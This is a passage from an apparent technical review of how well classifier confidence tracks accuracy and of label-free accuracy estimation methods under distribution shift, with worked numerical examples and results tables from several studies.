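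The finding did not extend to all later networks. Minderer and colleagues found that vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, neither of which uses convolutions, were among the most accurate networks and also among the best calibrated. To test whether pretraining explained the differences between network families, they pretrained BiT networks on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the amount of data made almost no difference to a small BiT, which had calibration errors of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. They suspect that architecture matters, since neither size nor pretraining accounts for the gaps between families, but they did not isolate its effect.

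Roschewitz and colleagues did find that classifiers they fine-tuned from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained for general use, were better calibrated than those they trained from scratch. The two results are compatible, because pretraining on more data is a different change from pretraining instead of training from scratch.

Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure calibration. Minderer and colleagues found that the relation between calibration error and accuracy among BiT networks could change sign when they sorted the same 40,000 images into 5,000 bins instead of 15. With only eight images per bin, chance alone creates a gap between confidence and accuracy. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) adds that the networks, training methods and test data have all changed since 2017. In the 2021 results, network families still differed after temperature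 scaling, so it is safest to check a common confidence cut-off separately for each family.

The more recent networks that Hekler and colleagues tested were underconfident instead. They compared ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA with an older ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt was more accurate than the Vision Transformer (86.2 versus 81.8 percent), but its underconfidence gave it a larger calibration error (0.094 versus 0.038).

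Average confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the calibration error, so the Vision Transformer's average confidence must be at least 78.0 percent. If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every bin, its average confidence was 76.8 percent. Ranking the two networks by average confidence would then put them in the wrong order, although their accuracies are more than four points apart. Ranking them by the share of predictions above the same confidence cut-off could easily produce the same error.

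Hekler and colleagues do not know whether the underconfidence comes from the architectures, the pretraining data or training techniques such as altering the images. Results on medical images suggest that architecture is not the whole explanation. After fine-tuning on four medical collections, ResNet and ConvNeXt were better calibrated than the two transformers tested, regardless of generation. A cut-off that suits ImageNet may therefore not suit a medical task, even with the same architecture.

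The study reports calibration errors but not the share of highly confident predictions. Anyone could calculate that share from *Data for "Beyond Overconfidence"* (2025), which contains the raw scores and correct labels for all six types of network. This would be an easy and direct test of using the same confidence cut-off for all of them.

CLIP and SigLIP are an extreme case. Li, Zhao and colleagues note that their raw similarity scores give nearly equal probabilities to all classes. Suppose there are 1,000 classes, and an image has a similarity of 0.3 to the best class and 0.2 to every other. The confidence is about 0.001 without a temperature and about 0.96 with a temperature of 0.01. The confident share of such a model therefore depends almost entirely on the temperature, which has no effect on the labels it predicts.

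### Opposite errors in common and rare classes

A network can also be overconfident about some classes and underconfident about others. According to Li and colleagues, networks trained on unbalanced data often mistake rare classes for common ones but seldom do the reverse. Their predictions of common classes therefore tend to be overconfident, and their predictions of rare classes underconfident.

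Suppose a network is tested on 100 images, half from a common class and half from a rare one. It labels all 50 common images correctly but mislabels 25 of the rare images as common. It gives each "common" label a confidence of 0.8 and each "rare" label a confidence of 0.6. Accuracy, average confidence and the share of predictions with confidence above 0.7 are all 75 percent. Yet only 67 percent of the "common" labels are correct, compared with all of the "rare" ones.

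Suppose a second dataset produces 50 labels of each kind, and each kind is right as often as before. Accuracy rises to 83 percent, but average confidence falls to 70 percent and the confident share to 50 percent. The match on the first dataset was perfect only because two opposite errors cancelled out. Changing the mix of labels was enough to make both confidence measures rank the two datasets in the wrong order.

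The direction of the error depends on how one groups the images. Zhao and colleagues grouped them by true class instead of predicted class, which is why their finding of overconfidence on classes with few training images appears to contradict Li and colleagues. In the example, the 50 images that truly belong to the rare class have an average confidence of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.5, so the network is overconfident about them, even though it is underconfident when it predicts the rare class. A correction has to use the predicted class because the true class is not available without labels.

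Zhao and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each predicted class. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 with noisy labels in half the classes, this reduced the overall calibration error from 6.50 to 1.19 percent, while a single temperature reduced it to 3.69 percent. The calibration error of the worst class fell from 21.09 to 5.46 percent, compared with 13.85 percent for a single temperature. When some CIFAR-100 classes had only a twentieth of the usual training images, a single temperature improved calibration for the large classes but worsened it for the small ones.

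### A cut-off for each class

MOVAL, the tool from Li and colleagues, applies the same idea to ATC. It takes the labelled validation examples that the network assigns to class $j$ and measures the accuracy $A_j$ of those predictions. It then chooses a cut-off $t_j$ so that the share of them above it equals $A_j$:

$$\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i:\,\hat{y}_i=j}\mathbb{1}[c_i>t_j] = A_j$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of validation examples assigned to class $j$. On new data, MOVAL compares each prediction with the cut-off for its predicted class and reports the fraction that pass. It can also fit a temperature for each class first.

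Li and colleagues tested MOVAL on six tasks with 6,572 test settings in total. Three were the unbalanced classification tasks mentioned earlier (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and skin lesions). In both CIFAR tasks, the largest class had 100 times as many training images as the smallest. The other three were segmentation tasks, in which a network labels every point of a heart, prostate or brain scan. The table shows the errors in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when the score is maximum probability.

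| Data | One cut-off | Cut-off per class | One temperature and cut-off | Temperature and cut-off per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 4.1 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 4.2 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Skin lesions, other institutions | 8.3 | 6.0 | 6.9 | 4.7 |

Separate cut-offs reduced the error on all three collections, though only slightly on CIFAR-100. Adding a single temperature made ATC worse on CIFAR-10 but better on the other two. Across four confidence scores and all the classification tests, separate cut-offs reduced ATC's average error from 4.38 to 3.50 points.

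The gains were larger for segmentation, where most of a scan is background and overall accuracy is nearly always high. Li and colleagues estimated the F1-score, which measures how well the predicted region overlaps the true one. Across the calibration methods, class-specific versions reduced the average error from 12.88 to 4.73 points on 2D scans and from 15.41 to 4.69 on 3D scans.

For classification accuracy, MOVAL's combined estimate had an error of 3.09 points, compared with 4.86 for the best existing method. Li and colleagues used different combinations for different tasks and metrics, so someone with a new task may not know which to choose.

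When the test data contained only the two rarest CIFAR-10 classes, class-specific calibration reduced the average error from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still too large for most uses. The invented example shows why. If 80 of the 100 images are rare and the network still recognises half of them, it produces 40 correct "rare" labels and 60 "common" labels, of which only 20 are right, so its accuracy is 60 percent. With corrections learned from the balanced data, two thirds of the "common" labels and all the "rare" ones would still be counted as right, giving an estimate of 80 percent.

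MOVAL also estimated precision (the fraction of predictions of a class that are right) poorly. With class-specific calibration, its average error in classification was about 27 points. Training methods that compensate for class imbalance also made accuracy harder to estimate, because they change the distribution of the probabilities. Li and colleagues suggest sharing parameters among similar classes in such cases, or when a class has too few examples. They found that about 60 validation examples per class gave stable results.

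### What recalibration restores on source data

Recalibration on source data works well for average confidence. In tests by Guo and colleagues on ImageNet, temperature scaling reduced calibration error from 6.28 to 1.99 percent for a 161-layer DenseNet and from 5.48 to 1.86 percent for a 152-layer ResNet. Each network's average confidence was then within two percentage points of its accuracy.

Temperature scaling also corrects the comparison between ConvNeXt and the Vision Transformer. Hekler and colleagues report that it reduced their calibration errors to 0.016 and 0.021, respectively. ConvNeXt's average confidence must then lie between 84.6 and 87.8 percent, and the Vision Transformer's between 79.7 and 83.9 percent, so the more accurate network has the higher average confidence. But temperature scaling barely changed Swin's calibration error, so this correction does not work for every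 network.

The link between accuracy and the share of predictions above a common cut-off is harder to restore, because even perfectly calibrated networks can have the same accuracy but different shares. Recalibration can correct general overconfidence or underconfidence, but it can't make networks equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the 523 ImageNet classifiers differed in that ability. With ATC, the share above a cut-off fitted to each network does match the network's accuracy on the source data, but only because ATC uses the source labels to choose the cut-off.

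Those labels also have to be right. In *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, Penso (2025) fitted temperatures on validation data in which 20 percent of the labels were wrong. For a ResNet-18 on chest X-rays, the calibration error was 1.92 percent before scaling, 1.52 percent after scaling with clean labels and 11.90 percent after scaling with noisy ones. Wrong labels make a network look less accurate than it is, so the fitted temperature lowers its confidence too much.

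The same noise would mislead ATC. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels are wrong, spread evenly over the other $K-1$ classes, a network with accuracy $A$ appears to have an accuracy of

$$\tilde{A} = (1-\epsilon)A + \frac{\epsilon}{K-1}(1-A).$$

With ten classes and 20 percent label noise, a network that is 90 percent accurate appears to be about 72 percent accurate. ATC would choose its cut-off to match the lower figure, so its estimate would be 18 points too low even on the source data. Penso solves the equation for $A$ and fits the temperature to the corrected accuracies, which reduced the error on the X-rays to 1.45 percent. This requires an estimate of the noise level, but not a clean label for every image.

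Temperature scaling may not improve calibration on new data, even when the temperature is fitted with clean labels. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a network's calibration error on heavily clouded images was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after.

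## How shifted and unfamiliar inputs break the relation

Temperature scaling can correct a network's confidence on data that resemble the labelled examples used to fit the temperature, but new data can differ in ways those examples do not reveal. Garg and colleagues prove that this problem limits every method of estimating accuracy without labels for the new data, including their own, average thresholded confidence (ATC).

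### Two accuracies for the same inputs

Suppose someone knows everything about the source data, including the labels, and everything about the target inputs. They still don't know how often each label goes with each target input. If the assumptions about the shift leave only one possibility for these frequencies, that person can calculate any classifier's accuracy on the target data.

The assumptions may allow two sets of label probabilities that differ for some target inputs. With two classes, a classifier could give each of those inputs the label that is more probable under the first set than under the second. Its accuracy would then be higher if the first set were true. But the source data, the target inputs and the classifier's outputs are the same in both cases, so any method would return the same estimate, which must be wrong in at least one of them.

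In an example from Garg and colleagues, each input is a single number, and each of two classes follows its own normal distribution. The target data mix the two distributions in new proportions. This could be a label shift, in which one class becomes more common but the inputs within each class look the same as before. It could also be a covariate shift, in which some inputs become more common but each input keeps the same chance of belonging to each class.

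A simpler example, with invented numbers, is a classifier that calls patients ill if they cough and healthy if they don't. In the source data, half the patients are ill, and 90 percent of the ill and 30 percent of the healthy cough. So 75 percent of patients who cough are ill, and 87.5 percent of those who don't are healthy. The classifier reports these two figures as its confidences, so it is perfectly calibrated on the source data. In the target data, coughing is more common.

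| | Source | Target, label shift | Target, covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who cough | 60% | 78% | 78% |
| Patients who are ill | 50% | 80% | 61% |
| Coughing patients who are ill | 75% | 92% | 75% |
| Confident share at a cut-off of 0.8 | 40% | 22% | 22% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 86% | 78% |

The confident share falls by 18 points under both shifts. Accuracy falls under the covariate shift but rises under the label shift. Unlabelled data therefore cannot show whether a lower share means lower accuracy.

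In Garg and colleagues' example, a classifier has the same accuracy under both kinds of shift if the classes are equally common in the source data and it divides them halfway between the two distributions. Their statement that the two shifts give different accuracies for every classifier is therefore not quite true.

Reweighting the source examples can correct for a shift if we know which kind has occurred. For the covariate shift above, each coughing source patient would count 1.3 times (78/60) and each of the others 0.55 times (22/40), which gives the correct accuracy of 78 percent. This works only if the source data contain examples of every kind of target input. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* that assuming a fixed relation between inputs and labels is little help with inputs unlike any in the source data.

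### A reliable feature and a misleading one

To study when ATC works, Garg and colleagues analyse a two-class problem with two features. The reliable feature always points to the right label, though more strongly for some inputs than others. The misleading feature usually agrees with the label but does not determine it. A trained classifier tends to rely on both.

Suppose the reliable feature adds between 1 and 11 points to the right label, with every value in that range equally likely. The misleading feature adds 5 points to the right label when it agrees and 5 to the wrong label when it disagrees. The classifier picks the label with more points, and its confidence rises with the size of the lead.

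The classifier makes no mistakes when the misleading feature agrees, because the right label then leads by at least 6 points. When the feature disagrees, the classifier is wrong if the reliable feature adds less than 5 points, which happens in 40 percent of these cases. ATC's cut-off must have as many predictions below it as there are errors. A lead of 2 points, or a confidence of about 0.88, meets this condition because the predicted label leads by less than 2 points when the reliable feature adds between 3 and 7, which is also 40 percent of the disagreeing cases.

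This cut-off remains correct when the misleading feature becomes less reliable. Accuracy is 96 percent when the feature disagrees with the label in 10 percent of source cases, and falls to 80 percent when it disagrees in half the target cases. ATC also estimates 80 percent, because the shares of errors and low-confidence predictions rise by the same amount. Garg and colleagues prove that this holds for any change in how often the feature disagrees with the label. In their simulation, average confidence, the difference of confidences and disagreement between networks did not track the change in accuracy.

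The guarantee requires enough source examples in which the feature disagrees, because only those determine the cut-off. If the feature disagrees in a tenth of 10,000 source examples, ATC's error is at most about 7 points with 95 percent probability. If it disagrees in only one in a hundred, the same bound requires 100,000 examples.

ATC can fail when the reliable feature itself changes. In the next table, the misleading feature disagrees in half the target cases, and the upper limit of the reliable feature falls.

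| Points from the reliable feature | Accuracy | ATC's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 11 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 to 9 | 75% | 75% |
| 1 to 7 | 67% | 67% |
| 1 to 6 | 60% | 70% |
| 1 to 5 | 50% | 75% |

Lowering the limit to 7 removes only right answers above the cut-off, so the estimate stays correct. Lowering it further removes right answers below the cut-off, which had offset the confident errors, and the estimate becomes too high. It rises from 67 to 75 percent while accuracy falls from 67 to 50 percent, so the share no longer ranks the datasets correctly.

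### New kinds of animals and objects

A network may also have to recognise types of a class that were missing from its training data, such as huskies when it learned "dog" from golden retrievers. BREEDS, a collection of four image sets, tests this by grouping ImageNet's classes into broader ones and putting different members of each group in the training and test data. Garg and colleagues tested DenseNet-121 on all four sets, using both ordinary and corrupted images. The table shows estimation errors in percentage points after temperature scaling, with negative entropy as ATC's score.

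| Image set | ATC, familiar kinds | ATC, new kinds | Average confidence, new kinds | Disagreement between two networks, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 4.19 | 6.63 | 21.64 | 20.61 |
| Entity-30 | 7.64 | 10.57 | 26.27 | 23.16 |
| Living-17 | 4.21 | 11.39 | 26.11 | 23.53 |
| Nonliving-26 | 10.26 | 18.26 | 29.87 | 29.56 |

ATC was the most accurate of these methods on new kinds, but its error was 18 points on Nonliving-26. On Living-17, its error was nearly three times as large for new kinds as for familiar ones. Anyone who had tested it only on corrupted images of familiar animals would have expected an error of about four points.

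Some individual cases are much worse than these averages. When Lu and colleagues plotted individual shifts of Nonliving-26 for a ResNet-50, ATC estimated an error rate of about 10 percent on some datasets where the actual rate was close to 100 percent. Around 90 percent of the network's predictions on those datasets passed the cut-off, although almost all were wrong.

Garg and colleagues fitted a regression from the difference of confidences to accuracy on familiar kinds, then applied it to new kinds. The error fell from 24.32 to 13.65 points on Living-17 and from 29.91 to 18.13 on Nonliving-26, but it remained large because the new kinds followed a different line. The other methods, including ATC, showed a similar gap between the two lines. One line may therefore fail even for a single network whose list of classes has not changed.

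### Confidence far from the training data

A more extreme failure occurs with inputs far from anything in the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that for a large class of networks, scaling up almost any input eventually brings confidence arbitrarily close to 100%. These networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

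A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, the raw scores are a linear function of the input plus a constant:

$$f(x) = Vx + a.$$

The matrix $V$ has one row for each class. As the multiplier $\alpha$ grows, the scaled input $\alpha x$ eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because the regions are convex and finite in number. Within that region, the gap between any two raw scores changes at a constant rate as $\alpha$ increases. If one class's score grows faster than all the others, its lead grows without limit and its softmax probability approaches 1.

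The theorem requires that no two rows of $V$ be identical in any region, since the gap between two classes with identical rows could stay constant forever. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. The theorem also excludes a negligible set of directions in which two classes tie for the fastest growth.

For example, suppose the scores for two classes in the outermost region are $2\alpha + 1$ and $1.5\alpha + 3$. The gap is $0.5\alpha - 2$, so confidence is 0.5 at $\alpha = 4$, 0.953 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.9997 at $\alpha = 20$. A temperature of 2 halves the gap and lowers the confidence at $\alpha = 20$ to 0.982, but a larger $\alpha$ raises it again. Therefore, no combination of a fixed temperature and a confidence cut-off below 1 can exclude all such inputs.

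Hein and colleagues tested this by scaling up random noise until a network reached 99.9 percent confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for the house numbers of SVHN. Most of the scaled inputs had pixel values too large for a valid image, and the theorem does not directly cover inputs with limited pixel values. But when the researchers moved the scaled noise back into the permitted range, at least 98.7 percent of the predictions still had a confidence above 95 percent.

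Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, argue that such scaling is a poor guide to how confidence behaves on ordinary unfamiliar images. Deep networks learn to respond to the features that distinguish their training classes. An unrelated image usually contains fewer of these features, or combines them in unusual ways, which tends to lower confidence. Pearce et al. showed a digit classifier about 100 million random black-and-white 9 × 9 pixel patterns, and the ones that received the highest confidence all contained digit-like shapes.

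### Inputs that belong to no known class

A network with only ten output classes must assign one of them to every input. If an input belongs to none of them, the label is wrong regardless of confidence. Accuracy on a dataset of only such inputs is zero, so any share of highly confident predictions above zero overestimates it.

Hein and colleagues set a confidence cut-off that 95 percent of a network's familiar test images passed, then measured what share of unfamiliar images also passed. They used this figure to judge how well confidence detects unfamiliar data, but it also directly measures the share of confident predictions on that data.

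| Network trained on | Unfamiliar images | Confident share |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | clothing | 12.1% |
| MNIST digits | random noise | 0.0% |
| SVHN house numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | house numbers | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-100 photographs | 71.5% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | random noise | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | house numbers | 86.5% |
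| CIFAR-100 photographs | random noise | 92.8% |

Few of the digit network's predictions on clothing and noise were highly confident, as should be the case. On house numbers, 78.3 percent of the CIFAR-10 network's predictions were highly confident, although none of its labels could be right. The network labelled 91 percent of its own test images correctly. On an equal mix of those images and house numbers, about 87 percent of its predictions would be highly confident and about 46 percent would be correct.

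An attacker can also raise the confident share on purpose with adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly to mislead the network. When Hein and colleagues did this to their test images, at least 99.2 percent of the altered images passed the same cut-off on each of the four networks. An attacker could therefore bring the share close to 100 percent while the labels became less reliable.

One remedy is to add noise images to the training data. Hein and colleagues trained a network to give every class the same probability on such images. For each noise image, they also searched nearby for the version with the highest confidence and trained on that. The CIFAR-10 network's share of highly confident predictions fell from 81.8 percent to zero on noise and from 78.3 to 11.8 percent on house numbers, with no loss of accuracy on its own test images. But the share barely changed on unfamiliar photographs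 from CIFAR-100, going from 71.5 to 71.1 percent.

Networks are probably confident about some unfamiliar photographs because the last layer gives them features similar to those of familiar ones. Pearce and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on each of five image collections, using the other four as unfamiliar data. A score based on entropy ranked a random unfamiliar image as more uncertain than a random familiar one 88.4 percent of the time. A score based on how common an image's last-layer features were in the training data raised this to 92.6 percent.

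Pearce and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point improvement to removing false confidence in regions away from the training data, and the remaining 7.4 points to overlap between familiar and unfamiliar features. Images with the same last-layer features also get the same raw scores, so no cut-off or confidence score can separate them. The split depends on how well the researchers estimated which features are common, since they counted any error in that estimate as overlap.

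Pretraining may reduce the overlap. A network pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned reached 99.5 percent at detecting unfamiliar images with entropy, and almost 100 percent with the feature-based score. However, it was tested on collections of satellite images, cancer images, pets, flowers and bean plants, which may be easier to tell apart. A network that detects unfamiliar images well can also still make many mistakes on familiar ones.

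### Adding the distance from the training data

Feature-based scores might also catch confident errors on known classes. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, call these errors silent because a system that automatically accepts confident predictions passes them on without warning. Confidence reduces a network's features to one number. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, has 768 features in its last layer, and at any input, small changes to those features in 767 independent directions leave the confidence almost unchanged.

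Their method, CANARY, looks for unusual features in some of those directions. It removes the 512 directions in which the training features vary most, because these mostly repeat what confidence already captures. It then measures the distance from the remaining features to those of the 100th-nearest training image of the predicted class. Finally, it compares both the confidence and the distance with those of correctly classified validation images and combines the results:

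$$S = w \ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r.$$

Here $s_m$ is the fraction of correctly classified validation images whose confidence is no higher than the new image's, and $s_r$ is the fraction whose distance is larger. Suppose $w = 0.9$ and two predictions both have $s_m = 0.5$, but one has $s_r = 0.5$ and the other has $s_r = 0.01$. Their scores are −0.69 and −1.08, so the prediction with unusual features ranks lower although the two have the same confidence.

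Shin and Kim tested each of five architectures on 77 shifted versions of ImageNet. Measured by AUROC, which was used earlier to compare classifiers, CANARY separated right predictions from wrong ones at least as well as confidence did in 379 of the 385 cases. But the gains were small, with average AUROC rising from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for ViT-B/16, from 0.8531 to 0.8576 for ConvNeXt-B and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 for EfficientNet-B4.

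Distance was usually a poor replacement for confidence. A standard method that ranks images by their distance from the nearest training images of any class had an AUROC of 0.494 for ViT-B/16, about the same as guessing. CANARY also cannot detect an image whose features are typical of the wrong class. Shin and Kim used the combined score only to rank predictions. It could replace confidence in ATC, but its small improvements in ranking are unlikely to remove estimation errors of 10 or 20 points.

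### Checking the mix of predicted labels

Radar detectors at sea face conditions that change by the hour. Zang and colleagues used 71 radar recordings from the coast of Shandong, China, made over three days in November 2022 as the sea varied from fairly calm to rough. They trained eight detectors, each on one recording, and tested each on the other 70, for a total of 560 tests. The targets were buoys, passing cargo ships and a simulated object they added to the recordings.

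With two classes, target and background, ATC's error was 27.09 points, compared with 32.17 for average confidence. Both methods usually overestimated accuracy, and their errors grew as the detectors got worse, which is when an operator most needs a warning. With five classes, ATC's error rose to 31.82 points. These figures give equal weight to each range of true error rates, so rare but severe failures count for more than in an ordinary average.

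If half the echoes are targets but the detector labels only 10 percent of all echoes as targets, at least 40 percent of its labels must be wrong, however confident it is. Zang and colleagues reduced the error to 3.76 points with two classes by using the method described earlier, which compares the detector's probabilities with the label proportions in the training data. A version with a fitted threshold reduced it to 2.17 points.

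Lu and colleagues had earlier tested the same approach on images and text. They assign each image a label so that the labels match the source proportions, and they choose the assignment that minimizes the sum, over all images, of one minus the network's probability for the assigned label.

Suppose half the source labels are "cat" and half are "dog", and a network gives "cat" probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70 to four new images. It labels all four "cat", with an average confidence of 0.885. To match the source proportions, two images must be relabelled "dog", and the method chooses the two with the lowest "cat" probabilities, 0.90 and 0.70. Subtracting the probability of each image's assigned label from 1 gives 0.01, 0.05, 0.90 and 0.70. These average 0.415, so the estimated accuracy is 58.5 percent. The threshold version counts a prediction as wrong if this difference exceeds a cut-off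 fitted on source data. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would estimate 50 percent.

The next table compares the estimation errors, in percentage points, of the threshold version and ATC using negative entropy. The results come from Lu and colleagues, who used different networks and training runs from those in the earlier BREEDS results.

| Target data | ATC | Matching label proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Entity-13, new kinds | 9.49 | 5.46 |
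| Entity-30, new kinds | 8.57 | 5.94 |
| Nonliving-26, new kinds | 16.56 | 10.46 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 3.37 | 1.70 |
| Amazon reviews by new reviewers | 1.54 | 2.01 |
| Online comments about particular groups | 2.30 | 4.68 |

Matching the label proportions reduced the error on new kinds by about 30 to 40 percent, though the error was still more than 10 points on Nonliving-26. On the online comments, matching them doubled the error because the proportion of toxic comments differed between source and target data.

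That failure illustrates the limit that Garg and colleagues proved. Matching label proportions relies on an assumption that the unlabelled data cannot confirm. In the coughing example, the classifier calls 78 percent of target patients ill. Someone who assumed that half of them were ill, as before, would conclude that the classifier's accuracy is at most 72 percent, when it is actually 78 or 86 percent, depending on the kind of shift. Likewise, a sudden increase in ships could make a working radar detector appear to be failing.

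### Labelling a few target inputs

Target labels can supply the missing information. In the coughing example, a doctor could examine 100 of the coughing target patients. About 92 would be ill under the label shift and about 75 under the covariate shift, a difference too large to be due to chance.

A small random sample of labelled target inputs can estimate accuracy better than an unreliable label-free method. With 100 labels, the average error of the measured accuracy is at most about 4 points. With 25, it is at most about 8, less than half ATC's 18.26-point error on new kinds in Nonliving-26. These limits hold for any kind of shift, including inputs from unknown classes, as long as the sample is random and its labels are correct. But on data where ATC is typically off by only 2 or 3 points, 100 labels could give a worse estimate.

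The confident share remains useful alongside such labels. Overall accuracy is $S\,a_{\text{high}} + (1-S)\,a_{\text{low}}$, where $S$ is the confident share and $a_{\text{high}}$ and $a_{\text{low}}$ are the accuracies above and below the confidence cut-off. The unlabelled data already give $S$ precisely, so we need the labels only to estimate the two accuracies. Suppose 80 percent of predictions lie above the cut-off, and 95 percent of those and 50 percent of the others are right. A simple random sample of 100 labels then estimates overall accuracy with a 95 percent margin of error of 6.8 percentage points. Taking 80 labels from above the cut-off and 20 from below reduces the margin to 5.8 points. If the shift has made confident predictions no more accurate than the rest, splitting the sample this way does not reduce the margin, but the estimate is still unbiased.

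Labels describe only the data they were collected for, so each new shift requires new labels. For photographs, an occasional check by a person may be enough. Zang and colleagues note that confirming what caused a radar echo often takes manual checking, other sensors or later analysis. The sea may have changed again before those labels are ready.
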